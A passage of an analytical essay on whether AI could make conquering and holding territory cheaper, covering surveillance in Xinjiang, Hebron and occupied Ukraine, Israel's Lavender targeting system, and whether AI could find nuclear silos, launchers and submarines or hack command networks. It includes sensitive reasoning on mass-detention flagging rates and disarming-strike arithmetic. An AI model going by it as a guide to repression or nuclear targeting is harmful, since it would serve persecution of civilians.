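| Detect resistance | Flag unusual behaviour, search messages | Checking flags, questioning suspects, running informers | Search homes and vehicles |
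| Arrest or kill | Find an address, guide a weapon | Entering buildings, taking and guarding prisoners | Restrain people without killing them |
| Administer | Process records, permits and payments | Teaching, judging, treating the sick, mending pipes | Repair and run public services |
| Keep agents loyal | Log where agents go and score their work | Inspecting and commanding them | Take the agents' place without falling to hackers |

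Software is most useful for recognising and tracking people, and least useful for physical work such as entering a house or guarding a prisoner.

### More software and more police in Xinjiang

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China that the Communist government has ruled since 1949. After a series of attacks by Uyghur militants, the government began a crackdown and, by credible estimates, held up to a million people in camps.

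The police there use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains how it works, based on code from the phone app that officials use to file reports. The platform gathers data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and links it to each person's identity card. It flags people who use a phone registered to someone else, consume more electricity than normal or leave their home district without permission. Many of these checks seem to be simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to another person. Human Rights Watch did not have access to the central system, so it could not establish to what extent the platform also used more advanced methods.

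Officials have to follow up the flags. Since 2014 the authorities have also sent 200,000 officials to visit households regularly and enter what they learn into the app. One official lamented that colleagues' eyes were red from working so hard to keep up with the platform. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes the same mixture of digital technology and grassroots organisation across China.

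Police hiring in Xinjiang rose steeply as the surveillance spread. Zenz (2018), in *China’s Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, counted 100,680 advertised security posts in the first year after Chen Quanguo became party secretary in August 2016, 13 times the annual average for 2009 to 2015. Most of the posts were for assistant police, who patrol, check identity cards and search phones. Zenz estimates that Xinjiang had about 113,000 police in 2017, or 4.8 per 1,000 inhabitants, up from about 21,000 ten years earlier.

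Adding the 200,000 visiting officials and an estimated 70,000 paramilitary police brings the total to about 16 per 1,000. This total is rough because the estimates come from different years and the officials may not all have served at once. But it is not far below the 20 per 1,000 that planners associate with serious insurgencies, even though the region has no insurgent army.

In Urumqi, the regional capital, 1,000 people monitored more than 160,000 cameras in 2016. An estimated 86,000 people, including volunteers, patrolled and managed the small zones into which the authorities had divided the city. Better software could replace the 1,000 people watching cameras, but most of the workforce was on the streets.

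Many of the new assistant police were Uyghurs. According to China Brief's *Chen Quanguo*, the jobs paid about 4,700 yuan a month in 2017, roughly 50 per cent more than the average wage in smaller private firms. In *Securitizing Xinjiang*, Zenz and Leibold (2019) argue that the hiring was itself a way to keep the region stable. Some of it therefore served to win loyalty, and the same surveillance might have worked with fewer police.

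The crackdown also made the territory less productive. China Brief reports that checkpoints nearly doubled travel times and that private investment fell 22 per cent in 2016, although growth had already slowed before Chen arrived. Heavy policing can therefore reduce *G*, the territory's worth to its ruler, as well as add to *H*.

When Associated Press journalists returned in 2021, the armoured vehicles and nearly all the razor wire had gone. Many of the cameras had gone too, so the change does not show that machines had replaced police. After mass detention, fear may have greatly reduced the need for both.

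### Why false alarms matter less to a ruthless occupier

Suppose 10,000 people in a conquered population of 10 million belong to a resistance movement, and a surveillance system flags 90 per cent of them but also 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 resisters and 99,900 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in twelve would be a resister. The system flags more innocent people than resisters because innocent people outnumber resisters by 999 to one.

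A police force that needed evidence against each suspect would have to investigate nearly 109,000 people to find the 9,000 resisters, but an occupier willing to punish innocent people could detain everyone the system flags. This would remove nine-tenths of the resistance by detaining about 1.1 per cent of the population, a smaller share than the Soviet Union deported from the Baltic states in March 1949.

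Officials in Xinjiang seem to have worked in much this way. According to a leaked bulletin described in The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, criminally detained 706 and put 2,096 under surveillance. They locked up 89 per cent of the people in these three groups. They had not yet dealt with most of the others. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019).

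Another leaked document lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) reports that the platform apparently flagged them and officials then evaluated them. Its analysis strongly suggests that the authorities detained the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. If so, the human check removed few false alarms. The authorities may not have regarded these detentions as false alarms, since they wanted to detain anyone they thought untrustworthy.

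Wrongly detaining many people can also create resistance. In the example, if one wrongful detention in eleven led a relative or friend to join, the resistance would gain about as many members as it lost. But the same detentions might frighten others into giving up. The outcome probably depends on whether angry people can find a group to join before the occupier finds them.

If better software wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of innocent people instead of 1 per cent, it would flag 9,000 resisters and only about 1,000 others. The occupier could then leave most people alone as long as they stayed out of the resistance. By Kalyvas's argument, this would give them a reason to stay out.

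### Face recognition in the West Bank

Israel has occupied the West Bank since 1967. In the city of Hebron, its army controls a district where Israeli settlers live among a much larger number of Palestinians. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* describes a face recognition system called Red Wolf, which witnesses encountered there in 2022. At one checkpoint, Palestinians pass through turnstiles under at least 24 cameras to reach work, shops and health care.

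Red Wolf compares each face with a database and shows a colour. According to Jordan News, green guides the soldier to let the person through, yellow to stop them for questioning and red to arrest them. When the software does not recognise someone, soldiers add the person's details to the database. A resident told Amnesty International that people whose names are missing may not be allowed through to their own homes. The army responded that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

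With the system, soldiers and informers need to know less about who lives where, but soldiers are still needed at the turnstile. A checkpoint is an unusually easy place to recognise people, because everyone has to walk past the cameras one at a time. To get the same coverage in open country, an occupier would have to build and guard many more barriers.

Israel has also automated a little of the guarding. In November 2022 the Associated Press reported that the army had mounted remote-controlled guns in Hebron and above the al-Aroub refugee camp. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps aim them, and a soldier at a screen decides when to fire. They can drive back a crowd without putting a soldier at risk, but they cannot search a house or take a prisoner.

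### Choosing targets in Gaza

During the war that began in October 2023, the Israeli army used AI to help choose whom to kill in Gaza. In the fullest public account, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

According to the article, as quoted by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war could use Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One source typically spent about 20 seconds on each name, just to check that the target was male. Officers knew that about 10 per cent of the people Lavender marked were misidentified, including some with only a loose connection to an armed group or none.

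According to The Conversation, other software alerted the army when a man marked as a target had gone home, often to his family. The army reportedly accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member of Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza (Fortune, 2024).

The army disputes the account of human review. It says the software only advises and people still make the key decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has formally made the decision but has hardly checked it. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

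The 10 per cent error rate is a share of the people Lavender marked, so it is not comparable with the 1 per cent in the earlier example, which is a share of all innocent people. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were errors, Lavender wrongly marked less than 0.2 per cent of Gaza's civilians. Gaza also had far more fighters relative to its population than the country in the example, so a larger share of the people marked would have been fighters even with the same software.

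Lavender shows that an army can automate most of the work of choosing bombing targets if it accepts the errors. But choosing targets is a small part of ruling a territory. Armed Hamas men were back on the streets of Gaza within days of the October 2025 ceasefire, after two years of war.

### Control of newly conquered people in Ukraine

Unlike China in Xinjiang or Israel in the West Bank, Russia has had to impose control quickly on people it conquered in 2022. It began with "filtration", a screening that many civilians had to pass before they could leave the area or move around it. Human Rights Watch reports in *We Had No Choice* (2022) that officials photographed people's faces, took their fingerprints, searched their phones and questioned them about their political views. Waits ranged from hours to nearly a month. The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale identified 21 sites in and around the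 Donetsk region that Russia and its allies used for filtration, including places for interrogation and detention.

Russia then imposed its passport on nearly everyone in the occupied regions, according to a 2024 Associated Press investigation. Residents needed one to prove that they owned their homes or to keep their pensions and health care. Such a requirement saves manpower, because people who depend on a government office will come to it and register themselves. It also fits Liberman's argument about why modern societies are easier to rule.

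In the spring of 2022, Russia rerouted internet traffic from the occupied Kherson region through a company in Crimea, which put it under Russian censorship and surveillance. Russia also shut off Ukrainian mobile networks, so residents had to use Russian ones.

Little of this required AI, but it did require people to conduct the interviews, run the offices and guard the prisons. Russia brought in its security service and National Guard, and recruited local people as police and officials. A very large Russian army was also fighting nearby, so it is hard to say how much control the surveillance would have provided without those troops.

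Resistance continued despite the surveillance. Residents of Kherson secretly sent the positions of Russian troops to the Ukrainian army, and a car bomb killed Dmytro Savluchenko, an official in the occupation administration, in June 2022. But Russia left the city only when Ukrainian rockets forced it out that November, and it still holds Melitopol and Mariupol.

### What surveillance does to unrest

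The strongest statistical evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares records of unrest across Chinese prefectures with police purchases of face recognition software. Police buy more of this software after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. The researchers therefore tested whether weather that makes protests more likely had a smaller effect on unrest where the police had already bought more of the software.

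They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the AI the police had acquired cut the effect of protest-prone weather by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half, while cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by other government departments did not have the same effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects better local government.

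The same paper finds that police forces hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs. This is the best evidence that surveillance software can replace some police. But hiring fewer people doesn't necessarily make a police force smaller, and the unrest was mostly protests and demands in places the government already controlled. We can therefore learn little from these results about a newly conquered population with weapons and help from abroad.

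Surveillance may also make control cheaper without reducing the number of police. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator who cannot identify opponents has to buy off the whole population, for example with public services. A dictator who can identify them through surveillance can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties as they introduced digital surveillance and found that arrests of activists and spending on security rose, while public services declined. An occupier might likewise save more on schools and clinics than on police.

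According to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu has also found that digital surveillance and human informers both deter people from taking part in politics, but that digital surveillance can spread with less resistance because it is less intrusive. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people obey routine rules more when the state watches them, but that this effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

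### How resisters adapt

People who know what a surveillance system can detect can try to avoid it by leaving their phones at home, meeting in person and using couriers, although these methods make it harder to organise anything large. An occupier with enough sensors can also treat missing signals as suspicious. The platform in Xinjiang flagged phones, identity cards and vehicles that had gone "off-grid". Looking for missing signals works best where nearly everyone normally carries a phone.

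Resisters can also attack the system. Before October 2023, Israel relied heavily on cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns along its fence with Gaza, and had relatively few soldiers there. On 7 October, Hamas used small drones to disable communications towers and some of the guns, then broke through the fence in many places. An occupier that replaces soldiers with machines needs enough reserve troops or spare machines to cope when part of the network fails.

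Outside help is even harder to stop through surveillance of the population. Ukraine can send drones over occupied territory from land that Russia does not control, and local people need only report a target. Surveillance may catch the person who reports it, but it does not stop drones from being built elsewhere. A population cut off from outside help, such as Xinjiang's, is much easier to control.

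### What more capable AI could change

Much of the evidence comes from older systems that could collect far more than people could examine. The platform in Xinjiang relied largely on simple rules, and its flags created work for officials. The commander of an Israeli intelligence unit complained of a similar "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, according to a +972 Magazine investigation quoted by Progressive Hub. Language models might remove this limit by reading intercepted messages as an analyst would.

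Suppose each of 10 million people produces 2,000 words of messages and phone calls a day, or 20 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 167,000 people. If a language model could do it for a dollar per million words, which is within the range of commercial prices, the work would cost $20,000 a day, plus the cost of transcribing the calls.

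In March 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations. The reporters did not establish whether the army was using it. That August the same outlets reported that the unit had stored huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft withdrew some of its services the following month. An occupier that depends on foreign companies can therefore lose part of its surveillance to outside pressure.

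A language model could also reduce false alarms by checking each flag against everything else known about the person. In the earlier example, a second check that kept 90 per cent of the flagged resisters but only 1 per cent of the flagged innocent people would leave 8,100 resisters and about 1,000 others. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both treated praying or having relatives abroad as suspicious, the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

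Collecting more intelligence does not guarantee that commanders will believe it. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for the October 2023 attack more than a year in advance, and that officers had judged it beyond the group's abilities. A better analyst might have persuaded them, but collecting more messages would not have been enough.

Automation could give an occupier more reliable agents. An app used in Xinjiang scores officials and records their location when they file information, which makes it harder for them to invent a home visit or quietly protect a neighbour. Robots would not desert, sell their weapons or need bribes to stay loyal. But the occupier would depend more on the few people who command and maintain the machines, and a single hack could disable many robots at once.

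Most of the physical work would remain even if analysts were no longer needed. Suppose that half of *H* is spent on identifying and watching people, a high estimate given how few of Urumqi's security workers watched cameras, and that software does nine-tenths of this work at negligible cost. In the earlier example, *H* would fall from 120 to 66, so a territory worth 100 would bring the conqueror 34. The war and outside penalties together cost 35, so the conqueror would lose 1 even if victory were certain.

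It paid in that example only because automated policing cut *H* by three-quarters, to 30. To achieve that reduction, an occupier would also have to automate most patrols, arrests and guard duty. Its robots would have to climb stairs, search rooms full of frightened people and hold a struggling prisoner without killing him, and people or other machines would have to recharge and repair them in a hostile town. An occupier willing to kill or expel the population could manage with much cruder machines.

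## Whether AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons

In the earlier example, conquering a nuclear state was worthwhile only if the chance of devastating retaliation (*q*) was below 0.7 per cent, even with automated policing. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, described three ways to defeat a second strike on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A state could destroy a rival's weapons before launch (a disarming first strike), cut the communications that carry the launch order, or intercept the missiles in flight. The more weapons the first strike misses, the more the attacker has to stop by the other two methods.

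AI could help with a disarming strike by making warheads accurate enough to destroy hardened silos, or by locating submarines and truck-mounted launchers.

### Silos

A silo is a hardened shaft in the ground that holds one missile. Satellites can photograph it during construction, so an attacker knows where it is and needs only to land a warhead close enough. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 100 metres, and half of the attacker's warheads do. By the standard formula for aiming errors, halving the typical miss from 100 metres to 50 raises a single warhead's chance of destroying the silo from 50 to about 94 per cent.

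Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that improvements of this kind have made nuclear arsenals much more vulnerable. They estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance by 2017. They add that arms control has increased the danger by leaving an attacker fewer targets to destroy.

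If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, firing two at each silo would leave 4 per cent of the silos intact, assuming the two chances are independent. A rival with 300 silos, about as many as China built in the early 2020s, would have 12 left. If AI-assisted engineering raised each warhead's chance to 95 per cent, fewer than one silo would survive on average. But the rival may launch its missiles before the warheads arrive, and an attacker's ability to prevent that depends more on warning systems and command networks than on accuracy.

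Accurate warheads can also be smaller. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that precise, low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one. That estimate counts only deaths in the country attacked and assumes the strike works, but a single surviving submarine could kill millions in the attacking country.

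Missile silos were vulnerable before modern AI. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* cites a secret 1983 American study, which found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Nuclear states have long known this, which is one reason they put some of their weapons on submarines and trucks.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Bombers on the ground are easier to destroy than silos. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used 117 small drones to attack air bases in Russia, including Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Its agents had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers took close to the bases. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control to let the drones out.

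Ukraine claimed that its drones had hit 41 Russian aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. Ukraine's security service said that pilots controlled the drones over Russian mobile networks, and that software could continue the attack if a drone lost its signal.

The attack shows that cheap drones can destroy nuclear-capable aircraft parked in the open at known bases, and that a nuclear state may lose part of its nuclear force without responding with nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons, but Moscow did not treat this attack as such a reason.

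The attack is poor evidence that anyone could disarm Russia. Ukraine did not have to find anything hidden, and the attack succeeded more because of about 18 months of secret preparation than because of AI. Most of the bombers survived, and Ukraine did not attack Russia's silos, mobile launchers or missile submarines.

The lesson extends to other weapons that spend most of their time at known places. Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, and most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be easiest, because the attacker would have to find only a few submarines. He admits that such an attack would take months of preparation across several military services. If the rival noticed the preparations, it could send its launchers and submarines away from their bases.

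### Mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries, raises and fires a missile. It is much easier to see than a submarine, but it can move while an attacking missile is on its way. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. To be sure of destroying a launcher, an attacker has to set off nuclear explosions across the whole area the launcher could have reached in that time. This takes up to a dozen warheads if the launcher is confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or leave them. Destroying 50 launchers at 36 warheads each would take 1,800 warheads, more than the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy.

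An attacker that could follow a launcher continuously would need fewer warheads, but it would have to correct their course in flight. American nuclear missiles cannot receive new targeting data after launch, because the United States fears that an enemy could interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Better software for finding launchers would therefore not be enough without new missiles that can receive updates in flight.

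Ordinary cameras in space cannot follow launchers continuously because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran say these occur together over land about 30 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar produces a detailed image by combining the echoes a satellite collects as it moves, and another kind of radar detects moving vehicles.

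In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated different groups of radar satellites searching for mobile missile launchers. He calculated how often they would detect launchers and how uncertain the attacker would remain about each launcher's position, then used the results to plan simulated attacks. An effective system would need at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. But the side hiding its missiles had several countermeasures that were cheap or already available, so he thought radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much more vulnerable.

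That conclusion is probably weaker on cost, because radar satellites have become far cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran compare the 21 large satellites in a 2007 US government study, which would have cost at least $33 billion to design and build, with small commercial ones that cost $5–10 million each. A small satellite can survey only about a hundredth of the area that a large one can, so by that measure alone, 2,100 of them would match the 21 large ones and would cost $10–21 billion. AI could reduce the price further and sort the images, which would be far too many for human analysts.

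The countermeasures look more durable. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that launchers can hide under netting or bridges and in tunnels. Pimpale accepts that within months a defender could cover patrol routes with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras, and put out decoy launchers. He argues that this would turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one. However, an attacker that knew where the covered roads were would still not know which stretch contained a launcher, and might have to destroy every covered stretch.

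A launcher can also be disguised as an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile that would travel in what looked like a normal articulated lorry. The country had hundreds of thousands of these lorries, and nobody could have picked out the ones carrying missiles, even with perfect images from space. Fetter and Sankaran add that generative AI could produce convincing fake radio traffic, and that a defender could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

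FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from an American think tank, argues that AI and other advanced technologies give the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces. An older study of China's DF-31 launchers, Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), reached a more mixed conclusion. It found that fairly simple countermeasures would hinder radar tracking, but that the launchers were still not guaranteed to survive because the American arsenal was so large. AI seems likely to threaten launchers whose owner has not prepared for it. If the owner has prepared, AI would probably find many launchers but leave the attacker unsure whether it had found them all.

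### Why submarines are hard to find

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine has probably failed. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and the sea is full of background noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

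Geography protects some submarines better than others. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean and patrol mostly alone. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, and their ports are near American allies, so they usually stay close to home in protected areas called bastions. An attacker knows roughly where a bastion is, but has to search it amid hostile ships, aircraft, mines and sensors.

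The main way to find a submarine is passive sonar, which picks up sound without emitting any. Software must constantly classify these sounds as a submarine or background noise, and a setting that misses fewer submarines produces more false alarms. Suppose a network of sensors makes a million of these classifications an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 10,000. It would raise 2,400 false alarms a day, and a ship, aircraft or drone would have to check each one. A navy cannot attack thousands of patches of sea at once, so it could not act on every alarm in the way a ruthless occupier can detain everyone its software flags.

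The submarine also moves, so it may slip into water that the searcher has already checked. If a ten-day sweep of an area would certainly find a submarine that stayed still, the usual formula for a random search puts the chance of finding a moving one at about 63 per cent after ten days and 95 per cent after thirty. The chance never reaches 100 per cent. After finding the submarine, the searcher still has to follow it until the moment of attack.

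### What AI adds to sonar

Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), the most direct recent study of the question, examines quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He finds that only using AI to process passive sonar signals can improve detection, and that the gains are incremental. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

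Stefanick gives physical reasons for expecting modest gains in detecting submarines. Software can pick a faint sound out of noise by using more sensors or a longer recording, but more sensors need a longer array, and the submarine may move away during a longer recording. The ocean also distorts sound as it travels, which limits what any algorithm can recover. He expects that new signal processing will not fully make up for quieter submarines.

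Submarines are also becoming harder to detect in some parts of the ocean. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming water is shortening the range at which sonar can detect them in most of the areas it studied.

Others expect AI to make submarines much easier to find. David Stupples of City St George's, a London university, predicts that AI will combine signals from ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels, and that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles describe an AI system that would cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. It also cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, who caution that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the submarines it was looking for. The 5 per cent figure therefore describes what might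 happen after a navy had built the sensor network, which is most of the difficulty.

Stefanick argues that the same technology will help protect submarines sooner than it helps attack them. Russia and China can install sensors, drones and mines near their own coasts more easily than a distant enemy can, and can use them to detect the attack submarines that come to hunt theirs. The number of US nuclear attack submarines also fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

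### Radar, lasers and underwater drones

Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that these protections could fail. He expects AI to automate much of the engineering work behind satellites and drones by the mid-2030s, making them cheap enough to search whole oceans. Radar satellites would look for submarines' wakes, and laser satellites would look for the submarines themselves. Underwater drones would then follow any submarine the satellites found.

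Using radar satellites to find submarines is doubtful on physical grounds. Fetter and Sankaran accept that a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect, but only in its most detailed mode. That mode covers a small area, so the searcher would already have to know where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves. Missile submarines have good reason to move slowly and stay deep, and cheaper satellites would not help if there were no surface waves to detect. Stefanick likewise finds no available evidence that radar can reliably search the open ocean for deep, slow submarines.

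A lidar satellite would not need a wake to find a submarine. It would send pulses of light into the water and measure how long the reflections took to return. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* puts the present limit at a depth of about 200 metres, which matches Pimpale's figure. Some people expect the limit to reach 500 metres, but progress beyond 200 will be hard because water absorbs and scatters light. If clear seawater removes 3 per cent of a laser's remaining light in each metre, only about five millionths of the light would survive a trip 200 metres down and back. Murky coastal water removes much more.

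Cloud and sea ice also stop lidar, as Pimpale acknowledges in his longer essay. He suggests that an attacker could wait for a clear day, but it would need clear sky over every submarine at roughly the same time, and some Russian submarines patrol under ice. Fetter and Sankaran's weather data suggest that clear skies over several places at once may be rare. In 2021, four American submarine and bomber bases had daylight and skies clear enough for a camera satellite at the same time for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. Lidar would do better because it works at night, though the weather over patrol areas may be worse.

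Underwater drones are the most plausible part of Pimpale's proposal, because they now have trouble navigating and making decisions without human help, and better software would directly improve both. But covering 30 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 265,000 drones if each could detect a submarine 6 kilometres away, the range Pimpale cites for a Chinese magnetic detector. The Sea of Okhotsk, one of Russia's bastions, would take about 14,000, but Russian ships and aircraft could hunt the drones there.

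Waiting outside a port and following each submarine as it left would be cheaper. But the submarine's owner has the advantage in those waters, since it can watch the exits and lead the submarine past friendly sensors that would detect a pursuer. A small drone would also struggle to carry enough power for a long pursuit, and diesel engines are noisy. Pimpale suggests small nuclear power sources, which would take a year or more to develop.

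Pimpale concedes that none of these methods would be decisive alone and that several have hard physical limits, but he argues that an attacker could combine them. Combining them would help when one sensor covers another's weakness, as when a drone follows a submarine through cloud-covered water after a laser has found it. It would help less against a submarine that is deep, slow and quiet, because depth weakens both the wake and the reflected light, and low speed reduces noise.

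### When the United States could track Soviet submarines

The strongest historical evidence against relying on submarines comes from the Cold War. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that American intelligence made Soviet nuclear forces much more vulnerable than most scholars had assumed. The United States invested heavily in tracking submarines and mobile missiles, and often succeeded.

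In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to cross the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten American cities. The United States had laid a network of listening devices on the seabed, which could detect the noisy Soviet submarines from far away because sound can travel hundreds of miles through some layers of the ocean. The network gave a submarine's rough position, and American aircraft and submarines then went to find and follow it.

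By the 1980s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in bastions near home. American attack submarines followed them there, with help from listening arrays towed by ships and from taps on Soviet undersea cables. The commander of the American Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

The American advantage in detecting Soviet submarines did not last. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, probably helped the Soviet navy learn how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Its later submarines were far quieter. The commander of American forces in North America told Congress in 2021 that a new class of Russian submarine was nearly as quiet as American ones. A retired naval intelligence officer said in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding Chinese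 missile submarines in a crisis.

This history shows that a second-strike force can be vulnerable for years before its owner fully understands the danger. But tracking nearly all the submarines would not have stopped the Soviet Union from launching missiles from its silos, and the United States never attempted a disarming strike. The United States also had unusual advantages, because early Soviet submarines were noisy and had to travel through narrow passages. China would have no similar advantage against American submarines, which can go straight into the open ocean.

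### Deception and the size of the lead

AI can help a state hide its nuclear weapons as well as find a rival's. Edward Geist argues this in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), challenging the expectation that AI will make the battlefield transparent. Software learns to recognise launchers or submarines from examples, and an opponent can use AI to design disguises and false signals that fool it. More sensors may then give the attacker more misleading data.

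The hider can also save its best deceptions for a war. If Russian launchers exercise in peacetime without their full set of decoys, an attacker has no examples of the full set with which to train its software. In Ukraine, both sides could adapt to each other's inventions over months of fighting, but Fetter and Sankaran doubt that an attacker would have that chance before a nuclear war.

Stefanick and Pimpale disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how far one side could get ahead. Stefanick assumes that the United States and its allies improve their sensors at about the same pace as Russia and China. Pimpale assumes that one side has a large lead in AI. He thinks the leading side could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years, while even very capable AI would need at least five to seven years to produce a new class of submarine.

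If those estimates are right, the rival's submarines could be vulnerable for a time, until it had better ones. In the meantime, though, it could change its patrol routes, send its existing submarines deeper, play recordings of submarines from decoys and guard its ports more closely. A leader in AI might keep up with these changes, but it would need a new way of detecting submarines to overcome the limits on how far light and sound travel in the sea. Pimpale mentions small detectors for the neutrinos that reactors emit, but the quantum effect he hopes would make them practical may not be physically possible.

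An attacker would also have to know that its system worked. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. In the 1980s, the United States could check its tracking of Soviet submarines by sending its own submarines after them. A navy could test an AI system in the same way, but this might alert its rival, and the test would only cover submarines on peacetime patrols with no decoys in the water.

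## Whether AI could block nuclear retaliation

If AI could reliably cut a rival's launch communications or intercept its missiles, an attacker would not have to find every submarine and launcher.

### How a launch order reaches the weapons

A nuclear command network has to detect an attack, let leaders decide how to respond and carry their order to the crews. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American network has more than 150 separate systems. Infrared satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars track the incoming missiles. Leaders confer from fixed and mobile command posts, and their order goes out through ground stations and satellites.

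Some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where they would probably survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so using AI to locate them more precisely would not help an attacker. Winter-Levy thinks AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or hit warning satellites. He considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to disable a command network, but also the hardest to assess, because governments keep both the flaws in these networks and their defences secret.

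Even a short disruption of the network could help the attacker. Pimpale points out that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If false or missing data kept the rival's officers in doubt for that long, its land-based missiles might still be in their silos when the warheads arrived. But the rival's submarines can wait for days before firing, so the attacker would have to keep the network down much longer to stop them from retaliating.

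### What AI systems could hack by late 2026

By late 2026, AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had reported that models were rapidly getting better at hacking. The best models could find unknown flaws in software and carry out long break-ins on test networks with little human help. Some had also got into real organisations' systems. Pimpale cites Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a sign that AI could find flaws useful against early-warning systems, though he thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack those systems outright.

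A model that succeeds on a test network may still be unable to reach a nuclear one. Testers usually connect the model to a network they know has flaws. An attacker has to get into a nuclear network first, often through private links and old or unusual equipment. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carried launch messages. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the weapons themselves are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable.

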